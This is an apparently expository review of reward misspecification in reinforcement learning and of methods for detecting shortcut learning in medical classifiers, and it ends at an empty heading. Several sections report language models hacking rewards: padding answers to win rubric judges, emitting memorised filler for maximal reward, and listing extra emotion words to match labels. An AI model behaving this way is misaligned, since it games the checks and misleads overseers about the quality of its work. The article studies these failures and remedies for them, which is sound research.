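*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) looks for faults in rewards with several terms. It reviews 19 papers on RL for self-driving cars, ten in detail, and proposes eight checks for a reward function, two of which need only arithmetic.

One test compares a drive in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for the comparison, and in seven of those nine, the crash earned a higher reward.

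The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how this can happen. It had five terms:

1 × progress in metres + 0.05 × gain in speed − 0.00002 × collision damage − 2 × overlap with the sidewalk − 2 × overlap with the other lane

Damage and overlap each range from 0 to 1. A parked car earns nothing, while a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route earns about 500 points for progress and loses at most 0.00002 for the damage. Each term measures something that matters to some extent in driving, but the weights make the penalty for a crash almost zero.

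The other check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Suppose a drive succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash. At some value of p, driving and staying parked are worth the same:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a drive. One of the reviewed rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. A step lasts 0.2 seconds, and in the simpler scenarios an attempt ends after 20 seconds. If a successful crossing takes 10 seconds and a crash comes after 5, the totals are 0.5 for success, −10.25 for a crash and −1 for waiting. The two sides are then equal at p ≈ 0.86, so this reward favours driving even if the car crashes once for every seven successful crossings.

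Knox and colleagues converted these thresholds into kilometres per crash and compared them with accident figures for US drivers. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

A realistic penalty for crashing could teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues write that training can avoid this by starting from a competent policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the agent improves.

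Knox and colleagues also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving as well as outcomes. One reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their reward design said they had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that this can fit a reward to one algorithm and one length of training. A different agent may then exploit faults that the first did not.

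### The same reward with a more capable agent

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by keeping a flawed reward fixed and making the agent more capable. The four simulations covered road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes, and an Atari game. For each, they wrote a true reward and one or more imperfect proxies (nine proxies in all), and trained agents on the proxies. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some simulations they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

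The larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five cases, the agent suddenly switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain network size.

| Fault in the proxy | Proxies | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right terms, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different terms for the same aim | 4 | 3 | 2 |
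| Measured in only part of the system | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic simulation, an RL policy drove a few cars that had to merge onto a highway among simulated human drivers. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy used average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which can earn a higher proxy reward. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 100 km/h and one is waiting to join. If merging slows all 21 to 90 km/h, the average is 90. If the waiting car never moves, the average is about 95, but that car never finishes its commute.

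Neither tests on the smaller networks nor a check for correlation between the two rewards would have revealed this in advance. For most proxies, the two rewards were correlated even in trained agents. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a way to detect unusual policies.

Nine hand-built proxies are too few to show which kind of fault is worst, and the count depends on what the researchers called the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost to a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk by giving more insulin, which cost more, but many people would consider the proxy the better objective. On the other hand, the paper lists one proxy for the Atari game as harmless, although it lowered the true reward when training went on for longer.

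### Grades for the reasoning

Language models trained on mathematics usually receive a reward with almost no detail, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAPO* that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a careful proof. GRPO also gives every response in a group zero advantage when all of them are correct, so a model learns less from this reward as it improves. As they trained Qwen2.5-7B, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent.

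One experiment used a more informative reward, in which a judge model that also saw a reference solution graded each response 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for reasoning with minor faults and 1 for fully correct reasoning. With these grades as the only reward, accuracy on a set of 674 olympiad problems reached 44.0 per cent by step 300. The answers then grew much longer, because long answers got better grades. By step 600 accuracy had fallen to 29.6 per cent, and within another 100 steps it was 2.4 per cent, while the average reward reached its maximum of 1.0. By then the model was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

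Tan and colleagues think the judge's mistakes led to more mistakes. If the judge mistakenly gives 0.5 to one long wrong answer in a group and the rest get 0, GRPO gives that answer a large positive advantage. The model then writes more answers of that kind, which give the judge more chances to make the same mistake.

Multiplying the grade by correctness, so that wrong answers earn nothing, prevented the collapse. But accuracy peaked at 46.7 per cent, hardly better than the 46.3 per cent from rewarding correctness alone. Their own method, PAPO, computes two advantages and adds them:

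A = A_outcome + A_process

A_outcome is the usual GRPO advantage for correctness. A_process normalises the grades among the correct responses only, and is zero for wrong ones. For example, in a group with one careful correct answer, one sloppy correct answer and two wrong ones, the multiplied rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which give advantages of about 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. PAPO gives advantages of 2, 0, −1 and −1, a wider gap between the careful and sloppy answers.

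PAPO raised peak accuracy on the olympiad problems to 51.3 per cent. Across five models and six benchmarks, it beat the same training without grades in 28 of 30 comparisons. The paper attributes part of the gain to groups in which every response is correct, but in those groups PAPO and the multiplied reward produce identical advantages. PAPO's improvement over the multiplied reward must therefore come from groups with both right and wrong answers.

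In such groups, PAPO can give a correct response a lower advantage than a wrong one. If 8 of 16 responses are correct and one of the eight gets a lower grade than the other seven, its advantage is 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, while each wrong answer gets −1. The results suggest this did little harm overall.

### A penalty for long lists of emotions

A model trained to recognize emotions also exploited length. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained it to name the emotions in a video in its own words. The accuracy reward ignored synonyms, so the model learned to produce long lists, in which extra words carried no penalty and might match a correct label.

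The researchers responded by multiplying the reward by a penalty whenever a list was longer than the correct one. One version divides the number of correct labels by the number of words the model gave, so giving six words for three labels halves the reward. All three versions they tried stopped the overlong lists. The performance score fell from 68.39 without a penalty to between 67.60 and 68.05 with one. Because that score also ignores synonyms, part of the small loss may be points the model should not have received for long lists. The strictest penalty made the reward deteriorate during training, so the researchers preferred the other two.

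This repair was easy because the fault was obvious and a program could count the words. But adding terms did not always help. When Lian and colleagues combined five rewards, for accuracy, format and three aspects of the model's reasoning, the model did worse than with accuracy and format alone. They attribute this to interference between the rewards.

### How a rubric becomes a score

For medical advice or an explanation of a research topic, there is often no single correct answer to check. Developers therefore use rubric rewards. They write or generate a list of criteria for each prompt, each with its own weight, and a judge model decides whether a response meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

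R = (weight of the desired criteria met + weight of the undesired criteria avoided) / total weight

Negative weights mark undesired properties, and the formula uses their absolute values. For example, a response to a question about headaches might need to list warning signs (weight 5), say when to see a doctor (weight 3) and not recommend antibiotics (weight −2). A response that lists the signs and avoids antibiotics, but doesn't say when to see a doctor, scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

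This is a composite objective with a separate set of terms for every prompt. It is easier to inspect than an overall mark out of ten, because a designer can see which criteria earned the points. It can fail because the judge credits a criterion that the response does not meet, or because the response meets every criterion and is still poor.

### Better scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. Three more capable models, not used in training, then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

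Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They then calculated the share of these criteria that all three outside judges rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

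With the weak judge, then, most of the new credit the model was receiving by the end of training was undeserved. The judge made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. It credited a multi-part criterion when the response met only some of the parts, assumed something the response had not stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a more controlled way to study such errors, by planting known biases in a judge and observing how they lead to gaming.

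A strong judge did not solve the second problem. The researchers compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The outside judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they compared the answers without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, again without a rubric, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall quality score fell by 1.02 points.

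The content of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that asked for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Criteria that asked the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 per cent. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6 per cent of the first kind to 42.5 per cent, while the share it met of the second kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Although a rubric can list what a good answer should mention, it cannot cover every way an answer might mislead.

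This explanation rests on correlations, and the researchers trained only one model for each setting. The evaluators were all language models, so they might share a bias. But one common bias among judge models, a preference for long answers, would have helped the trained model.

### Rubrics against a single score

Defenders of rubrics can reply that a single overall score is usually worse. It has no list of criteria to exploit, but designers can't see what it rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues' own results offer some support for combining detailed criteria with good judging. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the strong judge improved until the end of training. However, HealthBench also gives most of its weight (76.1 per cent) to things that should be present, so it may miss the same faults. PAPO is stronger evidence,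 because it measured success by correct answers, and adding grades for reasoning led to more of them.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, compared single scores with rewards tailored to each question. Their system does not use rubrics. Instead, an agent built on GPT-5 chooses or writes a suitable reward, such as a program that checks a numerical answer, or finds a reward model that specialises in the task. These are average scores on mathematics, programming, translation and conversation for Llama-3.1-8B:

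| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.81 |
| One general reward model (SkyLlama) | 23.47 |
| GPT-5 giving a single score | 39.89 |
| Rewards chosen by the researchers for each task | 33.56 |
| Rewards chosen or written by the agent | 41.73 |

Training with the general reward model cut accuracy on school mathematics from 60.5 to 11.3 per cent. A single score from a much more capable judge did nearly as well as the tailored rewards. The rewards the researchers chose for each task left the model worse than before training, although they were much the same kinds of reward as the agent used. Tailoring a reward to the task can help, but in this comparison the quality of the judge, and perhaps chance, mattered at least as much.

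### Changing the rubric during training

If a model learns to exploit a fixed list of criteria, designers can vary the list during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. If two responses differ only in whether the judge considers them "well-organized", and half the criteria are removed at each step, that difference produces an advantage in only about half the steps.

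The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade answers to questions from other datasets. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model reached its best grade from the stronger judge, 31.2 per cent, at about step 240. That grade then declined while the training judge's rose to 72 per cent. The fall was steeper in science:

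| Science, 8-billion-parameter model | Best grade | Average, steps 400–600 | Fall from best to step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 points |
| About 30% dropped | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 points |
| About 50% dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 points |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a better model than running to the end with dropout, but designers can find that point only with the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token.

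Dropout cannot remove the problem. If the criteria have equal weights, a response's average score over all possible subsets equals its score on the full list, so the objective is the same on average. A response that fools the judge on every criterion gets full marks whichever criteria remain. Dropout adds noise mainly to gains that depend on a single criterion, and the researchers present this only as a plausible explanation of the benefit.

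Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random removal. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5 per cent of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria as a group, which raises this to 50 per cent. The paper reports that Block Dropout further improved the stronger judge's grades.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, go further and start with a single criterion. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short fiction, adding a criterion every 100 steps and giving half of the total weight to the newest. A judge compared stories in pairs, and a story's reward for each criterion was the share of comparisons it won. The trained model beat the original in 73.9 per cent of comparisons, against 57.5 per cent for a model trained on a fixed rubric.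 Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. Because the method changes both when criteria are added and how the judge scores them, the comparison with the fixed-rubric model does not show how much each change contributed.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Designers can also look for loopholes before a model finds them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent writes a response that should pass every criterion despite a serious defect. A verifier confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect. A repair agent then rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the new version keeps the valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

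In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the response passes. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The researchers measured a rubric's quality by how often it gave the better of two responses the higher score. Their rubrics averaged 77.1 per cent over nine test sets, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question and 74.0 per cent for the best earlier method. When the agent wrote sample responses without trying to exploit the rubric, accuracy fell to 72.8 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the attacks.

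A rubric can more easily choose between two ordinary responses than withstand a model that has trained against it for hundreds of steps. As more direct evidence, the paper reports that its rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after RL. But the same language model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If it cannot recognise a false medical claim, for example, it will not use that claim in an attack or write a criterion against it, so a model in training could still earn full marks for making the claim.

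## Testing classifiers whose measured terms look good

A classifier returns only a label or a score, so its designers cannot read its output for signs of a shortcut, as they could with a written answer from a model trained on a rubric. Even when its error and fairness terms look good, they need a separate test to find out which features it relied on, and most available tests work only if someone already suspects a particular feature.

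Many of these tests come from medicine, where it is hard to define a shortcut. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that ignored sex or skin tone might diagnose worse. But a model that relies on them too heavily may miss breast cancer in a man. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues allow for both possibilities by calling a model's use of a protected attribute a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and the user decides what counts as considerable.

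### Shortcut testing

*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called ShorT. The researchers started with an ordinary network that looks for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Its feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, and its disease head turns those numbers into a diagnosis. A linear probe that estimated patients' ages from the extractor's output was wrong by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age. The effusion model had therefore learned some information about age without being trained to.

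To find out whether this information affected fairness, they varied the amount of it. They added a second head, which predicts age from the same features, and trained both heads together. Apart from a constant that balances the two errors, each training step changes the extractor's parameters θ as follows:

θ ← θ − η · (∇L_disease + s · ∇L_age)

Here η is the step size, L_disease and L_age are the errors of the two heads, and ∇ is the gradient. A positive s moves the extractor towards features that reveal age, and a negative s moves it towards features that hide age, while the age head is still trained to predict age. Brown and colleagues trained five models from different random seeds at each of 25 values of s between −0.1 and 0.1, for 125 models in all.

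For each model, they measured encoding with a new probe and unfairness with a version of equalized odds for a continuous attribute. They fitted one logistic regression of the model's yes-or-no answer on age among patients with effusion, and another among patients without it. The separation is the average size of the two slopes. A separation of zero means neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age. At 0.01, the odds of a positive answer change by about 10.5 per cent per decade of age, because e^(10 × 0.01) ≈ 1.105.

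The last step is to compute the rank correlation, ρ, between the age error and the separation. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on how the models rank on each measure. The sign is easy to misread because a large age error means a model encodes *little* about age. If encoding age makes the models unfair, those with the smallest age errors have the highest separation, and ρ is negative.

Brown and colleagues checked the method by altering the training data. In one version they mostly dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which strengthened the link between age and disease. In another they matched the ages. The AUROC and separation values below are for ordinary models without an age head.

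| Training data | Difference in mean age, with and without effusion | AUROC | Separation | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Link with age strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Ages balanced | 0.1 years | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (p = 0.22) |

ShorT found a strong dependence where the researchers had built one in and no significant dependence where they had removed it. The least fair model had the highest AUROC, so a designer who looked only at performance on data similar to the training data would have chosen it. Its performance dropped on test data without the exaggerated age difference.

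They also ran a simulation with handwritten digits, each with a small red or green square added. When the colour strongly predicted the label, ShorT detected the shortcut in all 50 runs. When the colour predicted it only weakly, ShorT flagged one in three of 50 runs, about the rate expected by chance.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

Models that encode an attribute equally well can differ greatly in fairness. Among models whose age error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0016 (a change of 1.6 per cent per decade) for those trained on the balanced data and 0.0384 (47 per cent per decade) for those trained with the strengthened link. An auditor who knew only how well a probe recovered age could not have told these models apart. The same problem led Lohaus and colleagues to supplement their probes with an imitation of the network's decisions.

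Brown and colleagues found a second example in a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly. It was also very unfair, with a separation between 0.058 and 0.076. The odds of a positive answer therefore changed roughly twofold with each decade of age, and the model was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Yet changing how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on fairness (ρ = −0.177, p = 0.075). The researchers suggest other possible causes, such as a condition that looks different in some patients, too few examples of those patients, or poorer labels.

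The acne result is better read as showing that age encoding explains little of a large unfairness, rather than none of it. Its correlation is not much weaker than the −0.224 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The p-value implies that only about 100 of the 125 models entered the calculation, and with all 125 the same correlation would have given a p-value just below 0.05. Researchers choose how many models to train, so a verdict based on significance depends partly on that choice.

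The result for race was clearer. Brown and colleagues trained models to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on X-rays from patients recorded as Black or White, and found a correlation of 0.469 between race encoding and unfairness. The correlation is positive because they measured encoding by how well a predictor recovered race. Some of the models that encoded less race information were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate, so the use of race was a shortcut.

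But encoding age less strongly does not always make a model fairer. When the task was to detect any abnormality in an X-ray, models that encoded age more strongly tended to be fairer. The researchers suggest that the ordinary model made too little use of age for this task. Removing age information as a precaution would have made the model less fair.

ShorT applies only to an attribute that someone has identified and recorded for each patient. Gradient scaling must also produce models that vary widely in how strongly they encode that attribute, and every subgroup must be large enough to estimate unfairness reliably. The separation measure detects only a steady trend with age, so it would miss a model that did worst on middle-aged patients. The result applies to a training method, and it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does or show whether the particular copy a hospital uses relies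 on it.

Whether the use of age counts as a shortcut also depends on how much accuracy the user will give up. With the original effusion data, models that encoded less age were slightly fairer but less accurate. A hospital that accepts this loss would call the use of age a shortcut, but a hospital that doesn't could consider it medically justified. Brown and colleagues excluded models with an AUROC below 0.8 from the calculation, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

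### What each test requires

Other tests need different information in advance:

| Test | What someone must know about the feature | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut testing | Its name, and its value for every patient | The ability to retrain the model many times |
| Trial in a new hospital | Nothing to measure accuracy, but group membership to measure fairness | Labelled data from that hospital |
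| Counterfactual test | Its name, and how to change it without changing anything else | Access to the model's answers |
| Saliency map | In practice, its name | Pictures that contain it |
| Subgroup discovery | Nothing | Labelled pictures on which the model fails, and someone to interpret the groups |

### Trials in new hospitals

The most direct test for a shortcut is to try the model on data from somewhere else. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training methods. They then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured unfairness by the error most likely to harm a patient, calling a sick person healthy.

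In Boston, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart missed it at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Training methods that concentrate on the worst-off group or remove information about age from the features could close this gap while keeping AUROC similar. But fairer models tended to do worse on some other measures. When the task was to recognise a healthy X-ray, for example, they tended to have larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies.

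Accuracy in Boston was a good predictor of accuracy elsewhere, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. The correlation between the fairness gaps in Boston and in the other collections was 0.98 for effusion and age. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and between 0 and 0.5 for another three.

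A model trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays wrongly called sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate there. On the Boston data, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points between them.

The researchers then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. Models whose features revealed the least about the protected attribute were fairer in new places than models with the smallest fairness gap, on average over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. The reported p-value, about 10⁻⁹³, is not good evidence for this difference. No rank test on two sets of 42 results could produce a number that small, so it probably comes from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the same results, and more resamples would make it even smaller.

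Yang and colleagues also found that, among models trained for the same task on the same data, those that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger fairness gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases they highlight. Brown and colleagues often found a link within a single dataset too, but it did not hold when they compared models trained on different data, so the two papers' results need not conflict. Both papers agree that encoding an attribute does not prove that a model uses it. But a model cannot use an attribute that its features do not contain, so low encoding offers some protection in an unfamiliar hospital.

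Testers can try a classifier on data from elsewhere without first guessing the shortcut, but they need labels. Only one of the five outside collections recorded patients' race, so a race gap could go unnoticed in the other four. Results from one hospital are also little guide to how the model will perform at the next. In MIT IMES's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, advises hospitals to evaluate any outside model thoroughly on their own data. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require such outside validation. *The Case for Local AI Development*, which concerns detecting lung disease in former miners in southern Africa, warns that marginalised groups typically suffer most when a model is used on a new population.

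### Changing one feature

If designers suspect a feature and can edit it, they can change it and see whether the answer changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a score. Suppose a hospital tag appears only on the X-rays of children who have not reached puberty. Take pictures without the tag that the model assigns to some other age class, add the tag, and count how many the model now assigns to the pre-puberty class:

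score = Pr(model answers "pre-puberty" after the tag is added | it answered something else before)

They treat a model as relying on the tag if the score is above 0.85, and as free of it if the score is below 0.1 for every class and every planted signal. Unlike a probe, this test directly measures whether the model uses a signal, and it needs only one model. But pasting a tag onto an X-ray is much easier than making a patient's lungs look 20 years older without changing the disease. Brown and colleagues could run this kind of test on their digits, where they controlled the colour of the square, but not on their X-rays.

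Tabular data is easier to edit than images, but the edited records may not make sense. In *Fairness is Not Flat*, Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026) trained an ordinary network to predict income from the Adult census records. Changing people's marital status to "Husband" changed 21.18 per cent of its predictions. Rodriguez-Alvarez then trained a simple linear model, removed any feature whose weight was more than twice the average, and trained a new network on the remaining features. The same edit changed 7.66 per cent of the new network's predictions.

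The rule removed one column, capital gains. Adding large capital gains to low-income records had changed all of the first network's answers and none of the second's, as expected, since the second network never received that column. Large capital gains are also a reasonable sign of a high income, and a rule based on the size of a weight does not separate good predictors from improper ones. The edit to "Husband" may produce records of female husbands if it leaves the other columns unchanged, and a network's answers on such records mean little. The evidence comes from a short preprint with one real dataset, but it suggests that removing one feature can change how much a model relies on another. That change was for the better here and for the worse in the UrbanCars tests.

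### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's answer. An engineer might therefore be able to find a shortcut without suspecting it in advance, for example by seeing that the map highlights a hospital tag. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a text tag, a pattern of stripes, and a slight blur of the background. They used their score to confirm which models relied on a signal, then compared the maps from those models with maps from models that did not.

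When a picture contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps highlighted the tag, but they often highlighted it for models that ignored it too. The researchers measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs, the simplest kind of map averaged 0.71 for models that used the tag and 0.76 for models that did not. The other three kinds averaged 0.76 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81, respectively. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. None of the four kinds reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

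An engineer who does not suspect the tag may also look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps the two sorts of model produced for such pictures. For hand X-rays, the maps from guided backpropagation were very similar (0.75), so nothing in them would have raised suspicion. The maps from the other three methods were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39), but an engineer with a single model cannot see this difference without a sound model for comparison.

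The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told some participants about possible spurious signals and said nothing to the rest. These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted signal, where 1 means "definitely not" and 5 means "definitely":

| Explanation shown | Not told about signals | Told about signals |
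|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but a rating of 3 is only the middle of the scale. Participants rejected the faulty model only when they both knew about the danger and saw a method that tests concepts chosen in advance, such as "striped pattern". That method also produced fewer false alarms than the maps, but it could not detect the blur.

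*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a common measure for comparing explanations. Adebayo and colleagues tested only some of the many explanation methods, all on image models, so their results do not rule out that possibility.

### Searching for groups that the model fails

Subgroup discovery looks for what a model's mistakes have in common. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) describes one method. The model first labels pictures that it has not trained on. CLIP, a separate network, then maps each picture to a point in a space that also represents captions. For each class, a linear classifier learns to separate the pictures that the model got right from those that it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary runs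 from easy pictures to hard ones.

Because captions have positions too, the method can describe the direction in words. It takes a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", at position r, and a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", at position c, and compares (c − r)/‖c − r‖ with the direction it found. The specific captions for which this vector points most strongly towards the hard end describe the failure.

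Jain and colleagues tried this method on a model that sorted celebrity photographs into old and young. In the model's training data, most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33 per cent of the pictures but 89 per cent of those that the method flagged as likely errors, and it did not use gender labels to find them.

They then applied it to chest X-rays with no planted shortcut. Among patients without effusion, many of the flagged X-rays were taken from front to back, which hospitals do when a patient is too ill to stand. Front-to-back X-rays made up 38 per cent of this class and 55 per cent of the model's errors on it. The model was wrong on 12.6 per cent of the class overall, so it wrongly reported effusion in about 18 per cent of the front-to-back X-rays and 9 per cent of the others. It may have been treating the front-to-back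 view as a sign of illness. The researchers could confirm the pattern only because the dataset recorded the view.

A model can make many errors on a group without having learned a shortcut. When Jain and colleagues removed most of the beavers from the training pictures of aquatic mammals, the model did badly on beavers because it had seen so few. The method also finds only the most prominent failure in each class, so it can miss shortcuts when a model has several.

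More recent work has concentrated on medical images. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) found groups on which a model was less than 60 per cent accurate, although it was about 90 per cent accurate on most groups. Breaking the results down by recorded attributes did not reveal any group with poor accuracy. One of the groups the paper found had 721 patients without the condition and 17 with it. The model was right about only 5 per cent of the group, so it must have given false alarms for more than nine in ten of the patients without the condition. A search for groups with poor accuracy tends to find some by chance, so designers should check the groups on fresh data.

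In the same paper, the groups discovered in one set of chest X-rays did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity, while those in a set of skin photographs corresponded well to the size and colour of the mark. This suggests that discovering groups complements an audit of protected attributes but cannot replace it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the related criticism that discovered groups may mean little to a doctor, and ties its own groups to features that people can interpret.

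It is hard to know whether a search for hidden subgroups has found them all. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) planted two artifacts in medical images, and subgroup discovery recovered a group for each combination. It also recovered the true performance gaps, which an analysis based on one artifact missed. The researchers could check these results only because they knew which artifacts they had planted, and real images come with no list of their artifacts.

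Benchmarks have the same limitation, and their scores can overstate how well a method works. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a benchmark with 886 settings, all with failing groups defined in advance, and usually ranks its own method first. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports a common score, Precision@10. For each known failing group, this score measures what share of each discovered group's ten most representative pictures belong to the known group, and keeps the highest share. If eight of the ten belong, the score is 0.8. Extra groups can never lower the score, so a method that reports one real group and 19 meaningless ones scores as well as a method that reports only the real one, even though a hospital using the first method would have to investigate all 20.

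The representation used to group pictures also affects which errors are found. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine takes a picture. Grouping pictures by the network's own features can therefore miss the differences that cause its errors. Jain and colleagues used CLIP for a related reason, since a network that has memorised pictures of a few old women in training may represent new ones quite differently.

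If the shortcut never fails in the validation data, the search has no mistakes to group, even with a good representation. Position in the pictures of stars and moons is one such shortcut.

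## Testing reinforcement-learning agents whose reward looks good

A rising reward during reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean that the model is getting better at the task. The usual test is to score the same behaviour with a held-out measure, which is not used in training, and plot that score alongside the reward. If the reward keeps rising after the held-out score has levelled off or fallen, the model has probably begun to exploit the reward. The models trained on rubrics showed this pattern when the training judge's grades kept rising while a stronger judge's grades fell.

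### Exact and approximate held-out measures

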